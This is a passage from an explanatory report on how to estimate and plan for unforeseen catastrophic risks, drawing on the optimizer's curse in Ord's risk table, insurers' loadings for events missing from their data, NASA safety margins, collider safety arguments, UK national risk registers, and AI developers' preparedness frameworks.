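- The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, with threats ten times as dangerous being about a tenth as common. titotal chose this shape because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow it.
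- About two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction, and the rest are further off. This is based on how widely experts disagree in surveys.
- The assessor looks at 100 threats, including any dismissed after a rough calculation.

The program then picks the threat with the highest estimate, compares that estimate with the threat's true probability, and repeats this thousands of times. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat had an estimated 6.64 percent chance of ending humanity when its true chance was 0.00002 percent.

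One commenter, dan.pandori, thought that the choice of parameters fully explained the result. The true risks covered only about two orders of magnitude and the estimates about eight, so errors would dominate. When titotal reran the model with a wider spread of true risks and smaller errors, the median overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100. Such a large change from a fairly small adjustment suggests that nobody should quote the 50,000 figure as a finding about the world. Even so, correcting for a 100-fold overestimate would turn Ord's 1 in 10 for AI into 1 in 1,000.

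Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out evidence and in effect assumes that very dangerous threats don't exist. With titotal's original settings, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the hundred threats has a true probability above 1 percent, so an assessor in that world who announces a 5 percent risk is almost certainly wrong. The two sides disagree about whether the real world is like that. Jack_S added that several people independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone had ranked it against other threats.

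The curse doesn't apply directly to a row for unforeseen risks. AI gets attention because people ranked it first, but Ord would have needed a residual row whatever number he put in it. In titotal's model, an estimate that nobody selected for its size is as likely to be too low as too high.

An error in another row could still affect the estimate for unforeseen risks indirectly. If Ord's figure for AI were 100 times too high, correcting it would lower the combined risk from every row except unforeseen risks from 15 percent to 5.7 percent. Keeping unforeseen risks at the same ratio to the rest would then make them about 1.3 percent, or 1 in 80. That correction is fairly small because engineered pandemics and "other" risks make up most of the remaining total.

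The historical argument is more vulnerable to criticism. Ord argues that people discovered most of the largest risks recently, so more large ones probably remain undiscovered. But he ranks the risks by current estimates, and the newest risks are also the least understood. titotal simulated 50 well-understood threats and 50 speculative ones. The two groups were equally dangerous on average, but the estimates for the speculative threats had larger errors. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although it was actually a quarter as dangerous. If similar errors have inflated the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, recent discoveries dominate Ord's table partly because they are recent. People would then have discovered fewer large risks recently than it seems, and the case for the 1 in 30 estimate would be weaker.

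Underestimates, by contrast, push some threats down the ranking, and an assessor may never list them. titotal expects that people are vastly underestimating a few threats, though he thinks even these are unlikely to end humanity. If so, more of the true risk lies outside the published lists than their authors suppose, even though the total is lower than they estimate. The simulation can show this only for unlisted risks, because somebody has already thought of and assessed every threat in it.

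## How insurers and engineers provide for hazards they have not identified

Insurers and engineers also work from incomplete lists of hazards, but they still have to decide how much money to set aside or how strong to make a rocket. Unlike people who estimate existential risk, they often find out later whether they allowed enough.

### Losses that have never appeared in an insurer's records

An insurer must hold reserves for the claims it expects to pay on policies it has already sold. Actuaries usually estimate these claims by projecting past claims forward, so the estimate leaves out any kind of loss that has never happened. This omission has been harder to defend since the European Union's Solvency II rules took effect in 2016. Article 77 requires the estimate to be the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, and a new kind of loss is one of the possibilities. Actuaries call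 such losses *events not in data*.

The directive doesn't mention a separate loading for them. *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*, a 2013 guide by a working party of actuaries, defines the loading as "the balancing amount" that turns an insurer's existing estimate into one covering every possible outcome. The loading is much like the implied residual, and its size depends on what the existing estimate already covers. Two insurers with identical policies could need different loadings because only one has reserved for a worrying court case. The loading can be negative, since a surprise ruling may favour the insurer.

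The guide reproduces three methods that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, suggested in 2011. One is to average the effect of past unexpected claims. If two unexpected kinds of claim in the past 40 years had each added 10 percent to reserves, for example, the average would be half a percent a year. Another is to list current threats and give each one a probability and a cost. Lloyd's examples included nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame and a tsunami hitting Florida. But Lloyd's thought it almost impossible to choose realistic probabilities for such things, and no list could cover every outcome.

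The third method, which Lloyd's encouraged, needs no list. It treats the recorded losses as a distribution with its upper tail cut off, and estimates how much the average would rise if the tail were put back. Krvavych (2015), in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*, tested the formulas that insurers use for this. The better one is

loading = p / Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ln(1 + CoV²)) − 1

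Here p is the share of the distribution that the records cover. If they include events up to those expected once in 50 years, p is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. CoV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the estimated reserves divided by their average. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula assumes that the full distribution is lognormal, with a long tail of large losses.

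For p = 0.98 and a CoV of 20 percent, the square root is 0.198 and Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.054. The difference is 1.856, and Φ of that is 0.968. Dividing 0.98 by 0.968 gives about 1.012, a loading of about 1.2 percent. The formula is an approximation, and Krvavych's correction factor of 1.102 raises the loading to 1.3 percent. An insurer with reserves of £100 million would add £1.3 million.

The same calculation for other assumptions gives these loadings:

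| Rarest events in the records | CoV of 20% | CoV of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 years | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 50 years | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 years | 0.7% | 2.6% |

The largest loading is about 15 times the smallest. An insurer can estimate the coefficient of variation from its own data, but the working party admitted that there is usually very little evidence about how much of the distribution is missing. Some insurers use a simpler formula with 1 in place of p in the numerator, which gives 3.3 percent for the worked example, about two and a half times the correct answer.

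In 2013 the working party found no agreement on method and no reliable benchmarks, and Lloyd's had told insurers not to treat its own illustrative figures as benchmarks. *Solvency II* (2014), from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, nevertheless told insurers to allow for events not in data, and added that a simple percentage uplift "without justification" was not an adequate method. A formula like the one above makes the insurer state its assumptions, but it can't show that they are right.

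### Asbestos, tsunamis and AI

Adding the missing tail to a loss curve works best when the missing losses are larger versions of the recorded ones. Asbestos claims were a new kind of loss. For decades insurers sold liability cover to companies that made or used asbestos, at prices that did not account for the diseases it causes. Those diseases can take decades to appear, so many of the claims were made on policies that had expired long before. A fire or motor insurer's records from the 1950s would have contained no sign of these claims, so even a carefully fitted curve would have missed them.

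But doctors had described the lung disease asbestosis by the 1920s, so asbestos wasn't strictly an unforeseen risk. Insurers' prices just didn't reflect what doctors knew. An insurer that had listed threats to workers' health and asked doctors about each one might have done better than one with a more sophisticated formula.

Insurers of buildings have a similar problem with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms or earthquakes to estimate the damage. Insurers often buy these models from specialist firms, and a model may leave out a related peril. The Prudential Regulation Authority gave the example of an earthquake model that doesn't cover tsunamis, and told insurers to make sure their own models did. If a model estimated an average earthquake loss of £10 million a year, and separate evidence suggested tsunamis would add 15 percent, the insurer would add a loading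 of £1.5 million for the missing peril. This loading allows for an unlisted risk, because someone has to notice the gap before anyone can estimate its size.

The regulator also warned about data that cover only a few recent years. A liability catastrophe such as asbestos produces claims on many policies at once. If the records don't include one, the policies look more independent than they are, and the insurer underestimates how large its losses could be in a bad year. An insurer creates the same problem when it removes unusual losses from its data as outliers.

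Insurers can also decline to cover a danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and he proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against them. He would like a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that the developers own together. It would have a reason to inspect their work, pay for safety research and refuse cover to a reckless company, because it would have to pay for the damage. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he writes that it did not fund the research.)

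He acknowledges that insurance doesn't always have this effect. Some insurers have set prices too low in order to win customers, and others have encouraged box-ticking instead of real precautions. His proposal should help most with hazards the insurer can recognise, since an insurer can't inspect for a fault nobody has described or give a discount for fixing it. The insurer could still reward general precautions, and its inspectors might discover new faults.

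The threat of having to pay is also limited by what the payer owns. Trout calls a company "judgment-proof" when its assets could not cover the harm it causes. Insurance partly corrects this by adding the insurer's assets, but no insurer could pay for an existential catastrophe, and after an extinction there would be nobody to claim. An insurer's incentive to reduce such risks would have to come from smaller disasters with the same causes.

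### Accidents that risk analyses left out

Engineers commonly use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a reactor or spacecraft will fail. They list the sequences of events that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities. Any sequence missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, which creates completeness uncertainty. The method is good at finding combinations of component failures that follow from how the system is meant to work, but worse at finding unintended interactions, such as a piece of foam breaking a wing.

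*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares several predictions with what happened later. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of its kind, estimated the chance of a core melting in an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 a year. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

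Benjamin and his co-authors think only Fukushima came from a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments didn't show operators clearly what was happening, a possibility the 1975 study had left out of its estimate. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not model. If only Fukushima counts against the prediction, the observed rate is about 1 in 15,000, which is close to the study's figure and suggests the analysts were roughly right about the accidents they considered.

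Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents in that time. The 1975 study also covered American reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design. But Benjamin and his co-authors count Fukushima as one accident, although three of its reactors melted down. Counting each reactor separately would raise the observed rate to 1 in 3,000.

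### The early Space Shuttle

NASA had more chances to check its estimates for the Space Shuttle, which flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost its whole crew on two flights. The first two rows below come from a news report on the space history website collectSPACE, and most of the others come from Benjamin and his co-authors.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
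|---|---|
| Managers, when the Shuttle began flying | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, at the same time | about 1 in 100 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full assessments, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| First flight, in hindsight (Benjamin and colleagues) | 1 in 12 |
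| First nine flights, in hindsight (collectSPACE) | 1 in 9 |

The managers' figure was too low by a factor of around 10,000. Wiggins relied on engineering judgement and was wrong by a factor of roughly 100 or more. Weatherwax, who relied more on failure data, came within a factor of three or four. The later rows aren't direct tests of the earlier ones, because NASA had made the Shuttle safer by then.

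The hindsight figures may be too high. collectSPACE also gives odds of 1 in 10 for each of the next 16 flights, ending with the loss of Challenger in 1986. If those odds and the 1 in 9 are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of safely completing the 24 flights before that one. Either NASA was lucky, or the analysts, who knew about both accidents, overestimated the early danger. But even a true risk of 1 in 50 would have been 2,000 times the managers' figure.

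A researcher who co-wrote the margins paper estimated how much a good assessment would have missed by taking the hindsight model and reducing the two risks that the accidents had revealed. Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk in the hindsight model was about five times the total after this reduction. A thorough analysis at that time would therefore have missed about four-fifths of the danger, although this figure depends on one person's judgement of what analysts would have known.

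Engineers knew about the hazard behind each accident. Before Challenger, they knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before the loss of Columbia in 2003, they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because so many earlier flights had succeeded. The word "underappreciated" in the paper's title covers both cases, but in this report's terms the Shuttle is better evidence of underrated named risks than of unforeseen ones.

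Those successes had not made the Shuttle much safer either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after major events such as the two accidents, when engineers could see what needed fixing. Changes could also increase the risk. Benjamin and his co-authors report that after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a safety directive, more debris struck the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80 percent.

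The Challenger disaster changed how NASA thought about probability. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the National Research Council later found that NASA relied too heavily on verbal assessments of risk and recommended that it use numbers more.

### How large a margin NASA might need

Most kinds of rocket were much less reliable at first than later. For 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches up to 1999. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to engineers finding and removing faults they had missed. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a great hurry, had a total initial risk about ten times the risk from known causes. The American Delta began with almost no risk beyond that from known causes, because its designers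 had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket.

From these cases they suggest how much a project should add for unknown and underappreciated risks. The margin is a multiple of the known risk:

| Kind of system | Margin as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with a risk that has levelled off | 0 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | about 1 |
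| New technology and time pressure, but safety ahead of cost | about 2 |
| New technology and time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 |
| New technology and extreme time pressure, with safety well behind cost or schedule | up to 9 |

Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and the margin for unidentified hazards is 4 times the known risk. The total risk is then five times the known risk, so the project must reduce the known risk to 1 in 500. Without a margin, NASA would accept a known risk of 1 in 100, even though the expected total would be 1 in 20.

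Benjamin and his co-authors use a multiple instead of a fixed amount because a repair often protects against more than the accident that prompted it. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the pictures could also show damage from tiny meteoroids. Good general precautions can therefore reduce known and unknown risks together, unlike a narrow repair to one component.

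The multiples are rough. They come from a few programmes, mostly in spaceflight, and the co-authors classified each programme after they knew its outcome. Still, a project manager can compare them with the next rocket's record. NASA projects already hold reserves for cost, weight and delays, and the agency's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued in 2014 that calculated safety needed a "healthy margin" too.

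### Safety factors and defence in depth

An engineer can also leave room for unknown causes without estimating their probability. A *safety factor* is the load a structure can bear divided by the largest load anyone expects. A cable that can hold 10 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 2 has a safety factor of 5. It should survive poor steel, some rust or a careless operator, even if the designer thought of none of them, as long as their combined effect doesn't exceed the spare strength.

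To use a safety factor, a designer needs to know how a cable can fail, but not why the load might be too high or the steel too weak. A large factor gives little protection against a different kind of failure, such as a fire that melts the cable's anchor, and it can be expensive. Aircraft designers commonly use a factor of only 1.5 for the structure because a much heavier aircraft could hardly fly, and they rely on testing and inspection to make up for the smaller margin.

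*Defence in depth* means placing several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. In many nuclear plants, radioactive material would have to escape from the metal tubes around the fuel, then from the reactor vessel and its pipes, and then from a containment building. If each barrier fails in one emergency in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one emergency in a million. The containment building protects people even if the fuel melts for a reason no analyst listed.

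The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that breaks all three at once, the chance of a release is about 1 in 10,000, and improving any single barrier further makes almost no difference. The Fukushima plant had several ways to power its cooling systems, but in 2011 one earthquake disabled nearly all of them by cutting the outside power supply and causing a tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators.

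### When measurements and arguments are wrong

Scientists face a related problem because their estimates of a result's uncertainty cover only the sources of error they know about. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two ways to allow for unknown sources of error, both of which use the disagreement between independent measurements of the same quantity.

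In the first, which Press published in 1996, each measurement is either right or completely wrong. If it is wrong, the scientist ignores it and relies on what seemed likely beforehand. Suppose two independent measurements each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Before allowing for how well they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. If an outcome had a 1 in 10 chance beforehand and the measurements seem to rule it out, it therefore still has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

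Bernal and Peacock's 2018 method assumes that every measurement contains some information but may be off by an unknown amount and less precise than reported. It needs at least two measurements, because one alone can't show how large such errors tend to be.

Hatfield tried both methods on three scientific problems. The ordinary range of uncertainty roughly doubled, but the probabilities of extreme results rose by many orders of magnitude. The two methods' estimates of those probabilities usually differed by a factor of about ten. Which method gives the higher estimate depends on how extreme the result is, because a biased measurement could produce a moderately surprising value, but a very surprising one is more likely if the measurements are worthless. Hatfield warns that both methods could still be wrong, for example if the measurements share an error that nobody suspects.

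Press used his method to estimate how fast the universe is expanding, at a time when astronomers' measurements differed by around 20 percent. Hatfield reports that the estimate proved accurate many years later.

Ord and colleagues make a similar allowance for the chance that the argument behind a risk estimate is flawed. When the estimated risk is tiny, that chance can matter far more than the estimate itself. They suggest estimating how often arguments fail by looking separately at the theory, the model and the calculation.

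- In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth, so the *theory* was inadequate.
- In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their *model* left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
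- Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though the *calculations* are simple and mistakes can kill.

The chance that an argument is sound is then P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough. Retractions are another clue to the failure rate. One statistical analysis suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and his co-authors treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors.

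### The collider case

Particle colliders are a good test because physicists had published very small risk estimates for them. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that stars would explode more often than they do if those collisions made dangerous strangelets. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

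The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. A one in a million chance of disaster given a flaw would then more than double the published limit.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument ignored survivorship bias, which also affects estimates based on humanity's long survival. Their replacement argument put the risk at under one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

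The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments against this worry, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to occur. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that became trapped in the Earth. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

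Ord and his co-authors still didn't think this settled the question. Suppose society would accept the collider if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume the probability was that low without a further argument.

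The weak point in their case is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, for which they also have no evidence. Physicists could reply that most flaws in the argument would leave the Earth safe, and that 0.15 percent is a high probability for a machine with no known way to destroy a planet. Ord and his co-authors accept that dropping a pencil needs no safety review, since not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A collider differs because physicists had described specific ways it might be dangerous. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter, because hardly anyone thought the risk was high enough to make a disaster likely in so short a time.

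### Applying these methods to existential risk

Ord and his co-authors' formula is the easiest to transfer, because it doesn't depend on a record of past losses. It has the most effect on the smallest estimates in Ord's table. The illustrative probabilities in their paper would raise his estimate for stellar explosions from one in a billion to one in a million, but would leave his total of 1 in 6 unchanged. The possibility of a flawed argument is a reason to distrust very low estimates, but it can't justify a residual near 1 in 30 without much higher probabilities than these.

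NASA's multiples can't be applied directly to Ord's table. NASA's margin corrects calculations that add up known failures and underestimate some of them. Ord's figure for AI is already a judgement about everything that might go wrong with AI, so much of what NASA would put in the margin belongs in his named rows. Those rows combine to about 13 percent, and his two residual rows come to about 5 percent, a multiple of about 0.4. A margin of 4 would put the residual at more than 50 percent. A multiple also stops making sense when the known risk is large, since a margin of 4 on a known risk of 25 percent would give a residual of 100 percent.

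The insurers' loading is less useful for existential risk. It gives the average cost of missing losses, which an insurer can pay out of many years of premiums, but humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe only once. It also assumes that the missing losses continue a pattern already visible in the data, and past disasters may be poor evidence of how likely much larger ones are, including extinction. Hatfield's methods need independent measurements, but people who estimate existential risk have mostly read the same books and heard the same arguments.

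NASA's findings about when a large margin is needed may be more useful than the size of the margin. Analysts missed a larger share of the danger when technology was new, work was rushed or safety was a low priority. These conditions can arise in a laboratory or an AI company as easily as in a rocket programme. An assessor therefore has reason to raise the residual when these conditions get worse, even without a good estimate of its starting value.

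Shuttle engineers learned most from accidents, which nobody can do with an existential catastrophe. But warnings about the O-rings and foam existed before the accidents, just as medical evidence about asbestos existed before the insurers' losses. Some risks that seem unforeseen to the people making a list may likewise be familiar to specialists they haven't asked, so they could find these risks by asking more specialists instead of waiting for a loss.

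## Planning for consequences when the cause is unknown

Governments often prepare for an emergency without knowing what will cause it. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of. Some critics of existential risk estimates argue that preparing for unforeseen risks is worthwhile, but that trying to work out their probability is a waste of effort.

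### How Britain chooses which emergencies to plan for

The British government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face. The latest edition, from July 2026, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They range from floods and blackouts to an attack on the British mainland.

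Under the Cabinet Office's 2023 *Risk assessment methodology*, officials first ask departments, scientists and outside experts which risks to include. The department responsible for each risk then describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after discarding highly unlikely variations. The department estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for deliberate threats such as terrorism. It also scores the harm on seven scales, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services.

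This system is poorly suited to existential catastrophes, since most would be among the unlikely variations that departments discard. If Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks is spread evenly over the century, the chance in any five years is about 0.17 percent, which falls in the register's lowest likelihood band (below 0.2 percent).

The Cabinet Office's assessment "does not aim to capture every risk". It is meant to cover a range of risks representative enough to serve as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) likewise accepts that its register of 28 risks can't include every major risk.

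British officials plan for unknown causes by looking for consequences that many of the scenarios share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. They work out how large each consequence could plausibly be and how long it could last, and use the results to write general plans. Suppose one scenario is a storm that cuts power to a million homes for five days, and another is a cyberattack that cuts power to three million homes for two days. A cautious planner would prepare for three million homes without power for five days. The plan would then also cover a four-day blackout in two million homes from a cause nobody had listed.

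Planning for consequences covers an unforeseen danger only if its effects are no worse than those of the dangers on the list. An incomplete list can therefore leave a country with plans that are too small, such as a blackout plan that wouldn't cope with an outage lasting six months.

### Covid and Disease X

The Covid pandemic tested this approach. A House of Lords committee examined Britain's preparations in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The 2017 risk register had separately listed pandemic influenza, which might make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and a new infectious disease, such as a novel coronavirus, which might infect several thousand people and kill up to 100. By November 2021, 166,730 people in Britain had died with Covid recorded as the cause. In a later speech, the committee's chair put the toll at about 211,000 (Parallel Parliament,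 2023).

The coronavirus estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, but Covid's death toll was well within the range for influenza. A planner who ignored the cause and prepared for the worst respiratory pandemic on the list would have expected a disaster of about the right size. The government believed it had more or less done this. It explained on the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* page that it had expected an influenza plan to overlap considerably with a plan for any other airborne disease.

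The overlap wasn't enough, because Britain had too little testing capacity to track the virus and stopped testing in the community in March 2020. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that officials had paid "monomaniacal attention" to influenza. Hospital beds help with any disease that makes many people seriously ill, but testing and isolation depend on how the disease spreads and when people become infectious, which planners can't work out from an estimate that half the population might fall ill.

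Covid was a new disease, but the risk of a coronavirus outbreak had been foreseen. In 2016 the government held an exercise on a large outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. An influenza exercise in the same year concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The committee found that the government had not acted on the central lessons of the influenza exercise before Covid arrived. A general plan would also have been of little use if nobody had carried it out.

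Since 2018 the World Health Organization has included "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic, on its list of priority diseases for research. Listing it encourages scientists to develop methods they can adapt quickly, such as vaccines that need only a new genetic sequence to target a new pathogen. In 2023 British officials replaced their influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario, a change welcomed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

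The 2026 guide gives the Disease X pandemic a probability of 5 to 25 percent over five years, or about 1 to 6 percent a year. Disease X is only partly unknown, so its probability can be estimated. Pandemics have happened often enough to give a rough rate, and the next one will probably spread and make people ill in one of a few familiar ways. A government could add a "Catastrophe X" to its register to cover the unforeseen risks in Ord's table, but officials would have no past rate to use and wouldn't know what to stockpile.

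### Whether a government can do without likelihoods

The peers concluded that "generalised resilience is the right response to the threat of increasingly unpredictable risk". They criticised likelihood scores partly because the uncertainty for some risks, particularly deliberate attacks, spanned at least a factor of ten. The classified assessment also looked only two years ahead, and Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that such a short outlook gives "the wrong answer".

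Some witnesses wanted to analyse consequences before causes. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his co-author Alexandra Freeman recommended starting with the effects that different disasters have in common. Jim Hall and his colleagues proposed looking for the points in infrastructure networks where a failure would cause the most disruption. Kristen MacAskill suggested replacing likelihood with *capability*, a measure of how well the country could respond to each impact.

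MacAskill's proposal comes closest to planning without probabilities, and it could expose weaknesses that planners miss when they score risks by likelihood. But it would be hard to use when money is short. A country would cope badly with either a month-long blackout or the impact of a large asteroid. If officials considered only the size of the disaster and the country's ability to respond, they would spend on the asteroid first, even though the blackout is much more likely.

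The committee also wanted a flexible target for spending on resilience. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the spirit of the report but rejected two of its recommendations. They accepted the principle of investing in resilience and promised further work on it, but set no target. The 2023 register kept the likelihood scores but extended the assessment period to five years for accidents and natural hazards.

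UK officials now combine general and specific plans. The Amber Book, a guide to how central government manages a crisis, is "risk agnostic", but the UK government (2025) describes it as the basis for plans that deal with particular risks. Combining the two seems sensible after Covid, when a plan for one disease was too narrow but a plan not tied to any disease would have omitted testing.

The register also changes after surprises. Defence Online (2026) reported that the latest edition added seven risks, including a "digital resilience failure". That entry draws on the global computer outage of July 2024, two years earlier. Adding risks after they occur can help a country prepare for a repeat, but an existential catastrophe would leave no opportunity to update the register.

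In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation over the following 30 years. Its list of hazards ended with threats from emerging technologies, a category broad enough to include dangers that nobody had described. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It had no chapter on technologies that had not yet emerged, and dealt with the law's broad category mostly in its chapter on AI. The law also called for a strategy to protect civilians after a catastrophe, and much of that work would be useful whatever the cause.

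### AI risks outside the named categories

Stockpiles do little to help a company find out whether its next AI model is dangerous. Rules for AI developers therefore include searching for unlisted risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, considering what they know about the model and about incidents involving similar ones. The code doesn't require them to estimate the probability that they have missed a risk.

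In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI wrote that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The April 2025 version divided capabilities into tracked categories, which can trigger safeguards, and research categories, which OpenAI would study further. To be tracked, a risk had to meet several criteria, including being plausible and measurable. Anthropic made a similar division in October 2024, when it listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it.

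These holding categories suit unlisted risks because a company can begin studying a danger before it knows how to measure it. A company can't add an unforeseen risk until somebody describes it, and may not be able to test for it before then. But it can still leave a margin of safety, for example by releasing a model to a small group first and watching for anything strange.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of the British register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition treated AI as a *chronic* risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually erode security or the economy, and officials assess them separately from emergencies. A gradual loss of control might fit that description, but a sudden one would need an emergency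 plan.

### Resilience on the scale of civilisation

Some critics of *The Precipice* compare existential risk with banking. Before 2008, many banks trusted calculations that made large losses look extremely unlikely. With more capital and a wider spread of investments, they would have earned less in good years, but fewer would have needed rescuing. These critics recommend the same protections, resilience and diversification, for humanity.

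Resilience would begin with what a small surviving population needs, such as water, food, medicine and shelter. It would also include what people need to rebuild, such as energy, materials and a record of how things work. Diversification means spreading people out, in remote refuges or eventually on other planets, so that one disaster is less likely to reach them all.

Food supply is one area where planning by consequence could work on this scale. A supervolcano or an asteroid impact could block sunlight for years, as a nuclear winter would. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research organisation, studies foods that people could produce in those conditions, including seaweed and food made from wood or natural gas. These preparations would also help if an unforeseen event blocked the Sun.

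The critics acknowledge that their proposal, which puts the survival of humanity first, could mean accepting enormous numbers of deaths, provided enough people remain to rebuild. They would still use the best available estimates to reduce particular risks, but only after building resilience up to an "acceptable level". They don't specify that level, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose it without considering how likely the disasters are.

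### How much resilience to buy

A government can sometimes decide whether to prepare for a disaster without knowing its exact probability. Suppose a food reserve costs £2 billion and would prevent £100 billion of harm if imports stopped. It is worth buying if the chance of needing it during its lifetime is above 2 percent. If war, crop disease and other known causes already make that chance 3 percent, officials can approve the reserve without considering unforeseen causes.

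If known causes add up to only 1 percent, the decision depends on whether everything else adds at least one more percentage point. This is still easier than choosing a precise figure, because officials only have to decide whether the total risk reaches the threshold. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* recommends a related approach, "least-regrets planning", which looks for measures that would be worthwhile in many of a range of scenarios.

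The need to estimate probability returns as spending rises. A second reserve might cost another £2 billion but help only if imports stopped for more than a year, so it would prevent an average of £20 billion of harm per stoppage. The chance of a stoppage must now exceed 10 percent for the reserve to be worth buying. Any decision to stop buying reserves therefore implies a judgement about probability, even if it is unstated.

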